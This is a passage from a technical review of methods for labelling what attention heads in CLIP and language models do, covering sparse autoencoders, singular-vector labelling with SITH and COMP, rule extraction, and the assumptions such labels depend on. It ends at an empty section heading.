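TextSpan and Head Pursuit give each head a single list, which works well if the head does a single job. Most of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small seem to do several. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected the ten learned features most closely tied to each head. They found that all ten were closely related for only 14 heads, and so estimate that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. For example, head 2 in layer 10 helps to copy digits from earlier in a text and to complete web addresses. When the researchers switched off the heads in that layer one at a time, removing this one harmed both tasks the most.

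When a head does several jobs, a list for that head mixes them, and switching the head off removes them all at once. Several groups have therefore labelled smaller units.

### Features learned from attention outputs

The features of Kissane and colleagues come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions. For each layer, they join the results of all heads, before the output matrix, into one long vector z and approximate it as

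z ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i

Each d_i is a learned direction of length one, b is a constant vector, and the weights f_i are zero or positive. Training pushes most of the weights to zero. In GPT-2 Small, an average of 3 to 21 directions are active at a time, depending on the layer. Replacing the real output with the approximation preserves 76% to 99% of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions. The researchers looked at 30 directions per layer and could interpret about 80% of them.

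The vector z has a block of numbers for each head, so each direction d_i splits into the same blocks. The norm of head k's block, divided by the sum of the norms of all the blocks, estimates how much of the feature comes from that head. A feature can therefore belong to several heads, which a method that treats each head separately would miss.

Autoencoder features can also distinguish heads that share a label. Heads 1 and 5 of layer 5 are both induction heads, which predict that a repeated text will continue as it did before. Head 1's features suggested that it needs at least two matching tokens. Kissane and colleagues checked this without the autoencoder by changing real texts so that only one token matched. Head 1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's stayed at 0.43.

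However, the directions come without labels, so someone has to read the texts that activate each one. Later work also raised doubts about the directions themselves. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) cites studies which found that autoencoders trained on similar data can learn entirely different sets of directions. A label may therefore describe one autoencoder rather than the model. Other studies found that a feature for a general concept may fail to activate where a more specific feature has taken its place.

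### The value-output matrix and its singular vectors

A head's weights already contain a set of directions that can be labelled without any training. Gentile and colleagues do this for CLIP's image encoder with SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads). They first multiply the head's value and output matrices to get a value-output matrix, W_VO = W_V W_O. In ViT-L this matrix is 1,024 by 1,024, but its rank is at most 64 because the head has only 64 dimensions.

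Singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into simple steps, here 64 of them. In step i, the head measures how much of a direction u_i its input contains, multiplies the result by a strength σ_i, and writes that amount of another direction v_i:

head output = Σ_i σ_i ⟨x̄, u_i⟩ v_i

Here x̄ is the attention-weighted average of the token vectors that the head reads. The u_i are the left singular vectors, the v_i the right singular vectors, and the σ_i the singular values. The vectors within each set are orthogonal to one another. Gentile and colleagues focus on the right vectors because these affect the image representation directly. The last four layers of ViT-L contain 4,096 of them, compared with 64 heads.

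To compare a right vector with text, SITH passes it through CLIP's final normalisation and projection. It then subtracts the average image vector from the result and the average text vector from each candidate text's vector. This narrows the gap between CLIP's image and text vectors. Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free, but the average image vector comes from CC12M, a large collection of web images, according to the supplement to *From Weights to Concepts*. Still, this average depends much less on the choice of images than TextSpan's variances do.

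### Describing a vector with COMP

Gentile and colleagues describe each vector with COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), a variant of orthogonal matching pursuit that allows no negative weights. The candidates are 1.35 million words and phrases from ConceptNet, a multilingual database of general knowledge. If r is the part of the vector that the chosen concepts leave unexplained, the score of a candidate g is

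score(g) = ⟨r, g⟩ + λ · (average of ⟨g, s⟩ over the concepts s already chosen)

The second term rewards candidates that resemble the earlier choices, and it is zero in the first round. With λ = 0, COMP is ordinary non-negative pursuit. The published labels use λ = 0.3 and at most five concepts. Here are four of them, with vectors numbered from the largest singular value down:

| Vector | Concepts and weights | Sum of weights |
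|---|---|---|
| L23.H8, first | pink red 0.31, red telephone 0.16, red and white factors 0.15, scarlet reds 0.15, red background 0.14 | 0.91 |
| L22.H7, first | late december 0.19, winterwear 0.18, barren trees in winter 0.17, winter buds 0.16, winter in valley 0.14 | 0.84 |
| L21.H11, fourth | ocean beach 0.13, surf culture 0.12, sandiego 0.11, catalina island 0.11, southern california 0.02 | 0.49 |
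| L23.H11, first | mcos 0.09, msfc 0.08, mvcs 0.08, mcls 0.07, µcs 0.07 | 0.38 |

SITH's labels agree with TextSpan's where both methods cover the same head. TextSpan labelled L22.H7 with the four seasons, and SITH finds a vector for winter in that head. TextSpan labelled L21.H11 with places, and SITH finds a vector there for Californian beaches. SITH also assigns red, purple, blue and orange to separate vectors in L23.H8, so one could remove a single colour.

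### How well the concepts fit

Gentile and colleagues compared COMP with plain non-negative pursuit and with taking the nearest concepts, using 5, 10, 20 and 50 concepts per vector. They measured fidelity as the cosine between the original vector and its reconstruction. To measure interpretability, they had the language model GPT-5-mini rate from 1 to 5 how clearly the concepts pointed to one theme.

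The nearest concepts formed very coherent lists but reconstructed the vectors poorly, and adding more of them hardly helped. Plain pursuit reconstructed the vectors well but often picked unrelated concepts, even when it chose only five. COMP fell between the two on both measures. No method reconstructed every vector accurately, even with 50 concepts. Gentile and colleagues suggest that some vectors contain noise that no concept describes.

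The printed weights limit how good the fit can be. All the vectors have length one, so a reconstruction can't be longer than the sum of its weights. After a least-squares refit, its length equals its cosine with the original vector. The cosine for the first vector of L23.H11 is therefore at most 0.38 in CLIP's shared space, and the five concepts explain at most 15% of the vector's squared length. The limit for the beach vector is 24%. For the red vector it is 82%, though the actual figure may be much lower.

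Fidelity was higher with ConceptNet than with three smaller pools: WordNet (153,000 entries), a list of about 15,000 common words and word pairs, and the 3,498 sentences of the TextSpan pool. ConceptNet's variety probably helps, since the 15,000-entry list leaves out near-synonyms such as "cherry red" and "scarlet red". But a larger pool also fits better by chance. If the candidates were random 768-dimensional vectors, the best match for a given direction would have a cosine of about 0.18 among 1.35 million candidates and about 0.13 among 3,498. Many of the weights in the published lists are no larger than these values, so a single concept with a small weight is weak evidence.

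Gentile and colleagues also replaced the right vectors of the last layer with their reconstructions, and CLIP classified images almost as accurately as before on four benchmarks. As with TextSpan's reconstructions, this result supports the choice of vectors but doesn't show that the words attached to them describe them accurately.

### Truer labels or tidier ones

COMP rewards concepts that are similar to those already chosen, whereas TextSpan's removal step favours texts that differ from earlier choices. For example, take a singular vector (0.96, 0, 0.28) and a pool containing "red" at (1, 0, 0), "crimson" at (0.96, 0.28, 0) and "round" at (0, 0, 1). Both COMP and plain pursuit choose "red" first, which leaves (0, 0, 0.28). Plain pursuit then chooses "round", which explains the whole remainder. In COMP, "round" scores 0.28, while "crimson" scores 0 for fit and 0.3 × 0.96 = 0.288 for its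 similarity to "red". COMP therefore chooses "crimson", and the refit gives it a weight of zero. The resulting list suggests a pure colour vector, although shape accounts for 8% of the vector's squared length.

Something similar may happen in practice. One list for the larger model ViT-H contains only "junior bridesmaids" and "pretty dress", although COMP could choose five concepts. Presumably the refit set the other three weights to zero. In the beach list, "southern california" makes the theme more obvious but adds almost nothing to the fit, because its weight is only 0.02. SITH prints the weights, so readers can spot low-weight entries, which they can't do with TextSpan's lists.

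The reward can also reinforce an accidental feature of the first string the search chooses. The supplement describes the first vector of L23.H11 as "the letter M", and four of its five concepts begin with m (the other begins with the Greek µ). But all five contain c and s. Once the search has chosen one such string, the reward favours strings that share its other letters, whether or not the head responds to those letters.

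Still, the reward could make labels more accurate when the unexplained part of a vector is mostly noise. Plain pursuit would choose the candidate that best fits the noise, and with 1.35 million candidates, one would usually fit by chance. COMP would instead choose another word for the main theme.

The interpretability ratings can't show which effect is more common. GPT-5-mini saw only the concepts and their weights, and rated how well the concepts belonged together, which the reward directly increases. In a second test, the researchers retrieved the CC12M images closest to each vector and asked a multimodal model how well they matched the concepts. SITH's descriptions scored higher than TextSpan's, but the instructions told the model to count symbolic and indirect connections and to "be imaginative". Because TextSpan describes whole heads, the comparison shows the benefit of a finer unit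 more than that of the reward. Running the same test on lists from plain pursuit would separate the two benefits.

### Editing single directions

Changing a singular value strengthens or weakens one step of a head without changing the other 63. Gentile and colleagues first tried this on Waterbirds, a test in which many birds appear against the wrong habitat, such as water birds on land. They had GPT-5-mini rate how strongly each vector's concepts related to backgrounds or locations, and set the vector's singular value to zero if it scored 3 or more out of 5.

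In another experiment, they multiplied each singular value by a factor that depended on how closely the vector's concepts matched the classes in a dataset. The factor never fell below 0.8. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Worst group" is the combination of bird and background on which the model is least accurate.

| Test | Unedited | Random edit | Whole heads removed (TextSpan) | SITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
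| Waterbirds, overall | 73.5 | 72.0 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 47.9 | 45.1 | 68.0 | 70.6 |
| Flowers 102 | 76.5 | 76.4 | – | 77.5 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 36.6 | 36.3 | – | 36.9 |
| DTD (textures) | 50.1 | 49.9 | – | 50.9 |

SITH raised worst-group accuracy by 22.7 points, and the random edits show that the gain depended on which directions were removed. But removing whole heads with TextSpan had already gained 20.1 points, so the finer unit added only 2.6. Labels for whole heads seem precise enough for most of this task. The gains on the other three datasets were at most one point.

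An attempt to suppress unsafe content had less effect. The test mixes safe and unsafe images and captions and measures how often the correct safe item appears in the top ten results. The edit raised this share from 38.9% to 40.4% for unsafe image queries and from 29.3% to 29.5% for unsafe text queries. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 62.3% and 46.3%. Both the edited and unedited models beat Safe-CLIP on safe queries. The editing rule is also odd, because it sets a singular value to zero if the concepts relate strongly to unsafe content but to −1 if they relate only moderately, so a weaker match can lead to a stronger intervention.

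Working from weights also lets one subtract a model's matrix before further training from its matrix afterwards and label the difference. Gentile and colleagues trained CLIP further on flowers, pets and birds. The heads' right vectors hardly changed. GPT-5-mini judged that most of the labels for the difference fitted the new subject. After training on flowers, the labels included "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower".

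### What the weights leave out

A singular value measures how strongly a head would respond to a direction, which matters only if real inputs vary along it. The variance of a head's output along a right vector v_i is

σ_i² × (variance of ⟨x̄, u_i⟩ across inputs)

Suppose one step has a singular value of 5 and another has a singular value of 1. If the input variances along their left vectors are 0.01 and 1, the output variances are 0.25 and 1. Ranking by singular value puts the first step far ahead, but the second contributes four times as much to the variance of the head's output. A direction with a large singular value may never even occur in photographs. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs and the attention weights also affect how much each direction contributes.

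TextSpan has the opposite weakness, since it can miss a function that its images never trigger. A simple remedy is to label the singular vectors from the weights, then run the model on sample images to measure how much the model uses each vector. This would again require a dataset, but only to rank the labels.

Images would also help with some puzzling pairs. According to the supplement, the first left vector of L22.H2 represents house rooms and the matching right vector represents outdoor locations. In L23.H4, the first pair reads women and writes men. If these labels are right, L22.H2 would move a picture of a bedroom towards the outdoors. The arbitrary sign of a singular vector can't explain this, because reversing one vector of a pair requires reversing the other. Gentile and colleagues present such pairs as evidence that a head reads and writes within one theme. They also report lower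 fidelity for left vectors, which they attribute to applying CLIP's final projection to a vector from earlier in the network. The left labels may therefore be wrong, or other steps of the same head may have a larger effect than these pairs.

### When singular vectors match the model's own features

Singular vectors are always at right angles to each other, but the directions that represent concepts often aren't. Suppose a head responds with equal strength to two perpendicular input directions, writing "red" at (1, 0) for one and "orange" at (0.6, 0.8) for the other. The first right singular vector is then (0.89, 0.45), halfway between red and orange, and the second is (0.45, −0.89), the direction of the difference between them. Neither matches a colour the head writes, and the second may have no good name.

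In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) examined when singular vectors match features, which are the directions a model uses to represent properties. They studied the query-key matrix, which determines how strongly one token attends to another, so their results apply to the value-output matrix only by analogy.

They first trained a small artificial model that stored 20 features in 10 dimensions. Its head had to attend from any token containing one particular feature to any token containing another. After training, the head's matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two features. Those features had also moved to right angles with all the others, which avoids the problem with red and orange. Training encouraged this separation by penalising overlap between features.

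Franco and colleagues also prove that, for a single pair of features, the singular vectors match the features exactly if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, the singular vectors are versions of the features corrected for the correlations among them. Even when the features were nearly as uneven as those in the most uneven layer of GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. Most of these results cover heads that need fewer features than they have dimensions. With more features than dimensions, some features had to share directions, but most singular vectors still matched a feature.

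No one can observe the true features of a real language model directly, so the researchers tested a consequence of the theory. If the singular vectors match features, a few of them should account for most of a head's attention to a token. In the language model Pythia-160M, one to four singular vectors were typically enough on a task that requires choosing between two names. When the researchers rotated the vectors at random but kept the singular values, a few vectors were no longer enough. The largest contributions often came from vectors with some of the smallest singular values. If value-output matrices behave the same way, labelling only the top few vectors of a head could miss its most important functions.

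Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, automatically labelled the top three singular vectors of both matrices for every head in Llama 3.2-1B, without using a text pool. A language model described each vector from texts that activated it, and a test then measured how well the description predicted which texts would activate the vector. They labelled the two ends of each vector separately, which matters because a head can write along either end, while COMP describes only one.

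In head 25 of layer 11, Cho and colleagues found separate vectors for Christmas, for Halloween and pumpkin spice, and for phrases that say where someone comes from. Labelling the whole head "Halloween head" would not have covered the last of these. The descriptions of the two holiday vectors scored 0.93 and 0.96, against 0.143 for random guessing, but those of many other vectors scored zero. They warn that high scores don't prove that a vector is meaningful, since earlier studies obtained plausible descriptions even for random features. An intervention gives better evidence. Setting one singular value of this head's query-key matrix to zero made "pumpkin" attend less to the Halloween-related words before it.

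### Rules for when a head writes

A list of concepts describes what a head writes but not what makes the head write it. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, look for the conditions. They train a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small, and use existing autoencoders to split the head's input into features as well. Each output feature then gets rules of up to three kinds:

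- A skip-gram rule promotes the output when two things appear in order. A Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule suppresses it. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" makes "English" less likely.
- A counting rule depends on which of two patterns occurs more often.

The rules come from two scores calculated from the weights. An attention score measures how strongly a feature of the current token attracts attention to a feature of an earlier token, and a value score measures how much that earlier feature promotes the output. The pair forms a skip-gram rule if both scores are high, and an absence rule if the attention score is high but the value score is negative. The pair "If" and "then" explains most of the activity of one feature in the first layer.

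Reading examples would rarely reveal an absence rule, because a text that suppresses a feature doesn't appear among the texts that activate it most. A TextSpan list would also miss such a rule, since it contains only what the head writes. It is unclear how common these rules are. In three different passages, Friedman and colleagues put the share of features at over a quarter, over a third, and a majority.

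About 100 skip-gram rules reportedly describe most features well, though results are worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the texts that activated a feature most strongly from texts that did not activate it at all. A hundred rules are also much harder to take in than a five-word label, and the output feature still needs a name.

### Pairs of neurons and heads

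Some versions of CLIP use a ResNet, a convolutional network, as the image encoder, with one attention layer at the end. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, take as their unit one neuron together with one head of that layer. If a neuron n feeds the layer directly and has the activation x_jn at image position j, its contribution through the head is

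(Σ_j a_j x_jn) × (row n of W_VO)

Only the number in brackets depends on the image, so the contribution always lies along the same direction, which one can compare with text vectors as TextSpan does. These directions don't have to be at right angles to each other, so two pairs could represent red and orange without the mixing that singular vectors cause.

Bu and Gandelsman find that only a small fraction of the pairs contribute much to the output. Some pairs represent a narrower concept than the whole neuron does, though others still mix several. Because each neuron has an activation at every image position, a pair also shows where in the image its concept appears. Bu and Gandelsman used these locations to mark out objects without further training, and did so more accurately than earlier methods for this kind of CLIP model.

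## What must hold for a label to be trusted

A label can be unreliable because the candidate pool lacks the right text or contains near-synonyms. Even with a perfect pool, labels from TextSpan and Head Pursuit are reliable only if six assumptions about the model and the data also hold. Any of these assumptions can fail while the labels still look reasonable.

### The direct effect is what matters

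Both methods label what a head adds directly to the final state. If a head affects the output mostly through later layers, its label can be accurate and still miss the head's main function.

Mean ablation on ImageNet showed that most of the direct effect in CLIP comes from the last four attention layers and very little from the MLPs. Even in ViT-H-14, the largest model that Gandelsman and colleagues tested, mean-ablating the MLPs lowered accuracy only from 77.95% to 76.30%.

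A harsher test in the ResiDual study produced larger losses. Basile and colleagues set everything except the attention heads' contributions to zero and classified images from ten other datasets. The table gives OpenCLIP-L's accuracy on four of them. The 19 selected heads (5% of the total) are those whose output correlates best with the model's output when both are restricted to the span of the class names' text vectors.

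| Dataset | Whole model | All heads only | 19 selected heads | 19 random heads | All heads, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| EuroSAT | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| SVHN | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Average of ten | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

Using the heads alone preserved most of the accuracy on average, but lost 15 points on SUN397. This loss may arise because setting the MLPs to zero also removes their average output, which can give some classes a fixed advantage over others. Mean ablation keeps that average. The MLPs may also contribute more to recognising scenes than ImageNet's objects. Mean ablation on SUN397 would separate these explanations. Until someone runs it, the claim that CLIP's MLPs have little direct effect is well supported only for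 ImageNet.

The late heads also depend on the earlier layers. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the class token's attention contribution to itself with its average, and ViT-L's accuracy fell by less than one point (from 75.25% to 74.38%). Nearly all the useful information therefore reaches the class token from the image patches, which the earlier layers have already processed. A label such as "letters" describes a late head's output, but the model may have recognised the letters much earlier.

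Nobody appears to have run the same ablation on the language models that Head Pursuit labels, and there are reasons to expect a different result. Basile and colleagues cite earlier studies that located factual associations mainly in middle-layer MLPs. Some middle-layer attention heads also influence the model's predictions mostly through later heads that read their output.

Kissane and colleagues studied an example of this in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence in which John and Mary go somewhere and John then gives an object to someone, and it has to predict "Mary". Heads in layers 5 and 6 detect that "John" has occurred twice. Later heads use this signal to direct the attention of a third group of heads away from "John", so that the third group copies "Mary". Earlier work had found that the signal contained some information about position but had not determined what kind. Sparse autoencoder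 features suggested that it encodes whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and".

To test this, the researchers replaced the output of both layers at the second "John" with the output from altered sentences. In one set, they changed the names and added text before and between them, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against removing the output altogether. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", the model retained 43%. The repeated name's position relative to "and" matters a great deal, but a list of the tokens these heads promote directly would probably not show this.

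It is reasonable for a direction label to describe the direct effect and leave out the indirect one, but not for a head label such as "Politics", which readers will take as a description of everything the head does.

### Text and head outputs share a space

TextSpan compares image vectors with text vectors, so it assumes that a direction means the same thing for both. CLIP's training encourages this, but the image and text vectors still occupy separate regions, which is known as the modality gap.

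If the gap were only a constant distance between the two regions, part of it would be harmless. TextSpan's scores ignore anything that a head adds equally to every image. They don't ignore what all the text vectors have in common. Suppose "red" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "round" is (0.8, 0, 0.6), where the first axis is shared by every text. A head's output varies along this shared axis with a variance of 1 and along the shape axis with a variance of 0.5. It writes nothing about colour. The scores are

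red: 0.64 × 1 = 0.64

round: 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82

"Round" scores highest, but "red" scores close to it only because of the part the two texts share. After the removal step, "red" still scores 0.16, so it would be the second label if no other text in the pool scored higher. Subtracting the shared part from both texts first would reduce the score of "red" to zero. SITH makes a similar correction by subtracting the average text vector, but TextSpan's published algorithm does not. Whether this matters in practice depends on how much real heads vary along the average text vector, which would be easy to measure.

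The table above contains good evidence that head outputs and text directions correspond. On MNIST, the 19 selected heads reached an accuracy of 0.84, against 0.54 for the whole model and 0.25 for random heads. Basile and colleagues did not rotate or retrain these heads, and they selected them without using image labels. The sum of the heads' outputs could not have matched images to digits so well if those outputs had been unrelated to the text vectors for the ten digits.

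The match can be good enough for classification and still give odd labels. When the researchers used SOMP to label the combined output of these heads on MNIST, the first three texts described images of three people, seven people and a pair of subjects. MNIST contains only handwritten digits. The pool included sentences about numerals, such as "An image of the number 3", so a lack of suitable texts cannot explain the result. CLIP may represent a written 3 and a group of three in similar ways. If the researchers did not centre the outputs before running SOMP, the part common to all the images may also have influenced the choice.

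In a language model, the assumption fails when a head writes information for later layers that no output token describes. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, has no token for "a repeated name that first came after 'and'". Such a head should have a low share of explained variance, but readers can notice this only if the researcher reports the share along with the tokens.

### Concepts are straight directions

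Labelling a direction assumes that a property increases along a straight line. To see how well this assumption suits the heads of vision transformers, Basile and colleagues measured the dimension of the heads' outputs on ImageNet in two ways. They counted the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance, which is a linear measure, and they used TwoNN, a method that can also handle curved surfaces.

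TwoNN compares the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, if the points are spread evenly at this small scale, the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds x with probability

P(ratio > x) = x^(−d)

The median ratio is 2 on a line but only about 1.04 in 20 dimensions, so the method can estimate the dimension from nearby points. A bend in the surface hardly affects the result.

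The linear dimension and the TwoNN estimate roughly agreed in the early layers. In later layers, the linear dimension kept rising, while the TwoNN estimate rose until about the middle of the network and then fell. The outputs of late heads thus seem to lie on fairly low-dimensional surfaces that curve through many linear dimensions. The first principal component also explains much less of the variance in late layers than in early ones, so a single direction best describes heads in the early layers, which have little direct effect on CLIP's output.

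Curvature can add a misleading label to a head's list. Suppose a head responds only to brightness and writes (−1, 1) for dark pictures, (0, 0) for medium ones and (1, 1) for bright ones. These points lie on a curve, so a single property produces two principal components, with 75% and 25% of the variance. "Bright" would be a good label for the first. The second separates medium pictures from both extremes, and TextSpan would still assign it a text, perhaps "High-contrast black and white". A reader would then credit the head with a property it doesn't respond to.

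The size of this problem is uncertain because the two measures aren't directly comparable. In the first MLP of OpenCLIP-L, the linear count was 6 and the TwoNN estimate was 9, although a curved surface can't have more dimensions than the flat space that contains it. TwoNN presumably included small variations that the 99% limit excludes. In the last MLP, the figures were 474 and about 18, a gap too large to attribute to the difference between the measures. The gap for an attention head must be smaller, because a head in this model has at most 64 dimensions.

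Using straight directions is also well justified, because CLIP classifies an image by taking dot products with text vectors. Any effect of a head on a class score therefore depends on how far the head's output extends along a straight line, and curvature can't make that measurement wrong.

Basile and colleagues also found that straight components were enough for many tasks. Their ResiDual method, which learns a separate weight for each principal component of each head and MLP, raised OpenCLIP-L's average accuracy on the ten datasets from 0.70 to 0.92. A version that used only the heads, and only the components covering 90% of their variance, reached 0.91. Curvature is therefore less a reason to distrust the first label than to doubt that a long list of labels describes separate properties.

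### Variance measures importance

TextSpan gives priority to directions along which a head's output varies most, but the model may make little use of them. Suppose a head writes the following vectors for four photographs:

- (3, 0.5) for a cat outdoors
- (3, −0.5) for a dog outdoors
- (−3, 0.5) for a cat indoors
- (−3, −0.5) for a dog indoors

The variance is 9 along the horizontal axis and 0.25 along the vertical axis. "Outdoors" would be the first label and would explain 97% of the variance.

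Suppose CLIP has to choose between "cat" at (0.6, 0.8) and "dog" at (0.6, −0.8). For the cat outdoors, the head adds 2.2 to the score for "cat" and 1.4 to the score for "dog". For the cat indoors, it adds −1.4 and −2.2. In both cases, the head favours "cat" by 0.8. The horizontal part changes both scores by the same amount, so it can't affect the choice. Replacing it with its average would change no decision, but replacing the vertical part with its average would remove the head's entire contribution to the task.

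A language model's final step turns token scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A head's output could therefore vary strongly along a direction that raises every token's score about equally, with almost no direct effect on the model's predictions.

The MNIST result in the table suggests that something like this happens in real models. Keeping only 19 heads raised accuracy by 30 points, so much of the other components' output must have interfered with recognising digits. The components that Basile and colleagues call noise are noise only for this task. Variation along "outdoors", for example, is essential for telling a kitchen from a beach, even though it doesn't help tell cats from dogs.

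This dependence on the task is also the best argument for using variance, which doesn't require choosing a task in advance. High-variance directions tend to be useful. When the researchers selected 19 heads by their correlation with the model's whole output, without using the class names, the average accuracy was 0.71. Using the class names raised it only to 0.73. They suggest that the first few principal components of the output often contain the information a task needs. SVHN was an exception, with an accuracy of 0.48 without the class names and 0.57 with them.

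To find out whether a particular labelled direction matters, one can average out the head's output along that direction alone and see which of the model's answers change. For a choice between two classes, there is an even simpler measure:

variance of ⟨c, t_cat − t_dog⟩ across images

Here c is the head's output and t_cat and t_dog are the two text vectors. In the example, this variance is 0.64, and all of it comes from the vertical direction, which TextSpan ranks last.

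### The dataset is representative

A label describes a head's behaviour on a particular set of inputs. A label based on trivia questions, for example, would probably omit the role that head 2 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small plays in completing web addresses.

Basile and colleagues checked how far the principal components of vision heads change from one dataset to another. They compared ImageNet with 13 other collections, including drawings, satellite images, street numbers and 10,000 images of random noise. For each head, they repeatedly paired the two most similar components that were still unpaired, one from each dataset. They then scored each pair and combined the scores:

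s = cosine × w₁ × w₂

similarity = √( Σ s² / Σ (w₁ w₂)² )

The weights w₁ and w₂ indicate how strongly each dataset varies along its component. In the second sum, both lists of weights are sorted from largest to smallest. If two datasets have the same two components, with weights of 3 and 1 in both, the similarity is 1. If the weights in one dataset are swapped, it falls to 0.47. The similarity is therefore lower when the components are in a different order, which is appropriate here because the order determines which labels come first.

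The printed formula may miss matches between principal components because it uses the largest cosine rather than the largest absolute cosine. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the same component can point in opposite directions in two datasets, and the formula would score such a pair as a poor match. The researchers' code may correct for this.

Early heads had almost the same components in every dataset. Similarity fell with depth, and in the last layers only a few heads per dataset stood out. These heads fit their labels fairly well:

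- L22.H7, the seasons head, stood out on several datasets with outdoor scenery, most clearly on satellite images.
- L22.H11, which distinguishes shades of grey, behaved very differently on ImageNet and on greyscale drawings of the same classes.
- L23.H10, the counting head, was highly active on both MNIST and SVHN.
- L23.H1 was also active on both digit sets, but it responded to random noise as well, so its activity on digits says little about numbers.

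Basile and colleagues conclude that the roles of specialised heads are remarkably stable, and they report a correlation of 0.97. This correlation is across models, and means that a dataset whose components resemble ImageNet's in one model also tends to resemble ImageNet in another. The components can still differ between datasets. Similarity falls in the late layers, which is a reason for caution because those layers contain the heads that people label.

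ResiDual provides better evidence that ImageNet is broad enough. It trained its weights once with principal components from ImageNet and once with components from each target dataset. In OpenCLIP-L, both sets of components gave the same average accuracy, which was 0.92 for the full method and 0.91 for the reduced one. ImageNet's components therefore seem to cover the directions needed for the other datasets. But training could adjust the weights in either case, and two sets of components can cover the same directions while producing different first labels.

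In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron in BERT, an older language model, can suggest one simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another. The same was true of directions that combine several neurons. They attributed this partly to the narrow range of sentences in each dataset and recommended testing on several datasets.

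Later work also tests labels on more than the strongest examples. Kissane and colleagues examined a feature that, in a two-layer model, predicts "board" when the current word appeared earlier in the text followed by "board". They wrote a simple rule to detect such cases and compared it with the feature at every level of activation. Strong activations fitted the rule closely, but some weak ones did not. In a million tokens, they found 68 cases where the rule applied but the feature stayed inactive, often because another word was a better candidate. A similar test for TextSpan would compare a label with the head's output on all images, not just the few that score highest.

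### One head is the right unit

Labelling heads one at a time assumes that each head's output makes sense by itself. A head may have several functions, which is a familiar problem, but a single function may also be spread over several heads, each of which contributes too little to be noticed.

Suppose eight heads all write the same signal for "winter", with a variance of 1. Each head also varies along five directions of its own, with a variance of 2 along each. All the directions are orthogonal, and the signals along them are independent. In a single head, "winter" accounts for 1/11 of the variance and ranks sixth, so a list of five labels would leave it out.

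The eight winter signals reinforce one another when the heads are summed, so their combined variance is 8² = 64. The private directions contribute 8 × 10 = 80 in total, but only 2 each. "Winter" is therefore by far the largest direction, with 44% of the variance, even though none of the eight published lists would include it.

The autoencoders of Kissane and colleagues can reveal such cases, because one feature can draw on several heads. Before a threshold is applied, the activation of a feature is a sum with one term per head:

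activation = w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + … + bias

Here z₁ is the output of the first head before the output matrix, and w₁ is the part of the feature's weights that reads it. One can therefore see, for any text, whether the feature comes from one head or several. The method covers only heads in the same layer, and its results depend on the autoencoder's quality. The researchers caution that their estimate of heads with multiple roles rests on human judgement and a small sample of features, so they may have overlooked some heads with a single role.

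The best evidence for treating heads as units comes from SVHN. A linear map trained on OpenCLIP-L's combined output reached an accuracy of 0.75. The reduced version of ResiDual, which adjusts each head separately before adding them up, reached 0.85 with about a forty-fifth of the parameters. Maiorca suggests that specialised heads hold useful information that becomes hard to extract when the model combines all its components. Averaged over the ten datasets, though, both methods had an accuracy of 0.91.

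One can also label a group of heads directly by adding their outputs before running the search. Basile and colleagues did this for the 19 heads selected for a dataset of traffic signs. The first three texts were "An acute triangle", "The number thirty" and "Image with a single road sign", which all suit the subject. For the model's whole output, the third text was "Serene beach sunset". Choosing heads by task is convenient, but it would miss a group that works together on something nobody thought to test.

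The checks in the following table mostly need only the model, some inputs and the outputs already collected for labelling.

| Assumption | Symptom of failure | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| The direct effect is what matters | Removing the head's direct effect changes little, but removing its output during the run changes a lot | Compare the two removals, using averages rather than zeros |
| Text and head outputs share a space | Unrelated texts get similar scores, or a token list explains little variance | Subtract the average text vector and report the variance explained |
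| Concepts are straight directions | A later label separates medium cases from both extremes | Plot the outputs along the first two labels and compare linear and nonlinear dimension |
| Variance measures importance | Averaging out the first label's direction changes no answers | Average out one direction at a time on several tasks |
| The dataset is representative | The first labels change with the collection | Repeat the labelling on different datasets and test the whole range of outputs |
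| One head is the right unit | A property is weak in every head but strong in their sum | Label sums of heads, or measure each head's share of a feature |

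## How the labels are tested

Researchers have tested the labels from TextSpan and Head Pursuit in four ways. They have rebuilt CLIP's output from the labelled directions, looked at the images that score highest on a label, removed heads that share a name, and reversed or amplified heads while the model runs. Rebuilding the output can show that the chosen directions capture what the heads contribute, but not that the labels describe those directions correctly. Looking at the images connects a label's words to a direction. Only removing, reversing or amplifying heads can show that the model uses their output, and for these two methods researchers have done this to whole heads rather than single directions.

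### Rebuilding CLIP's output

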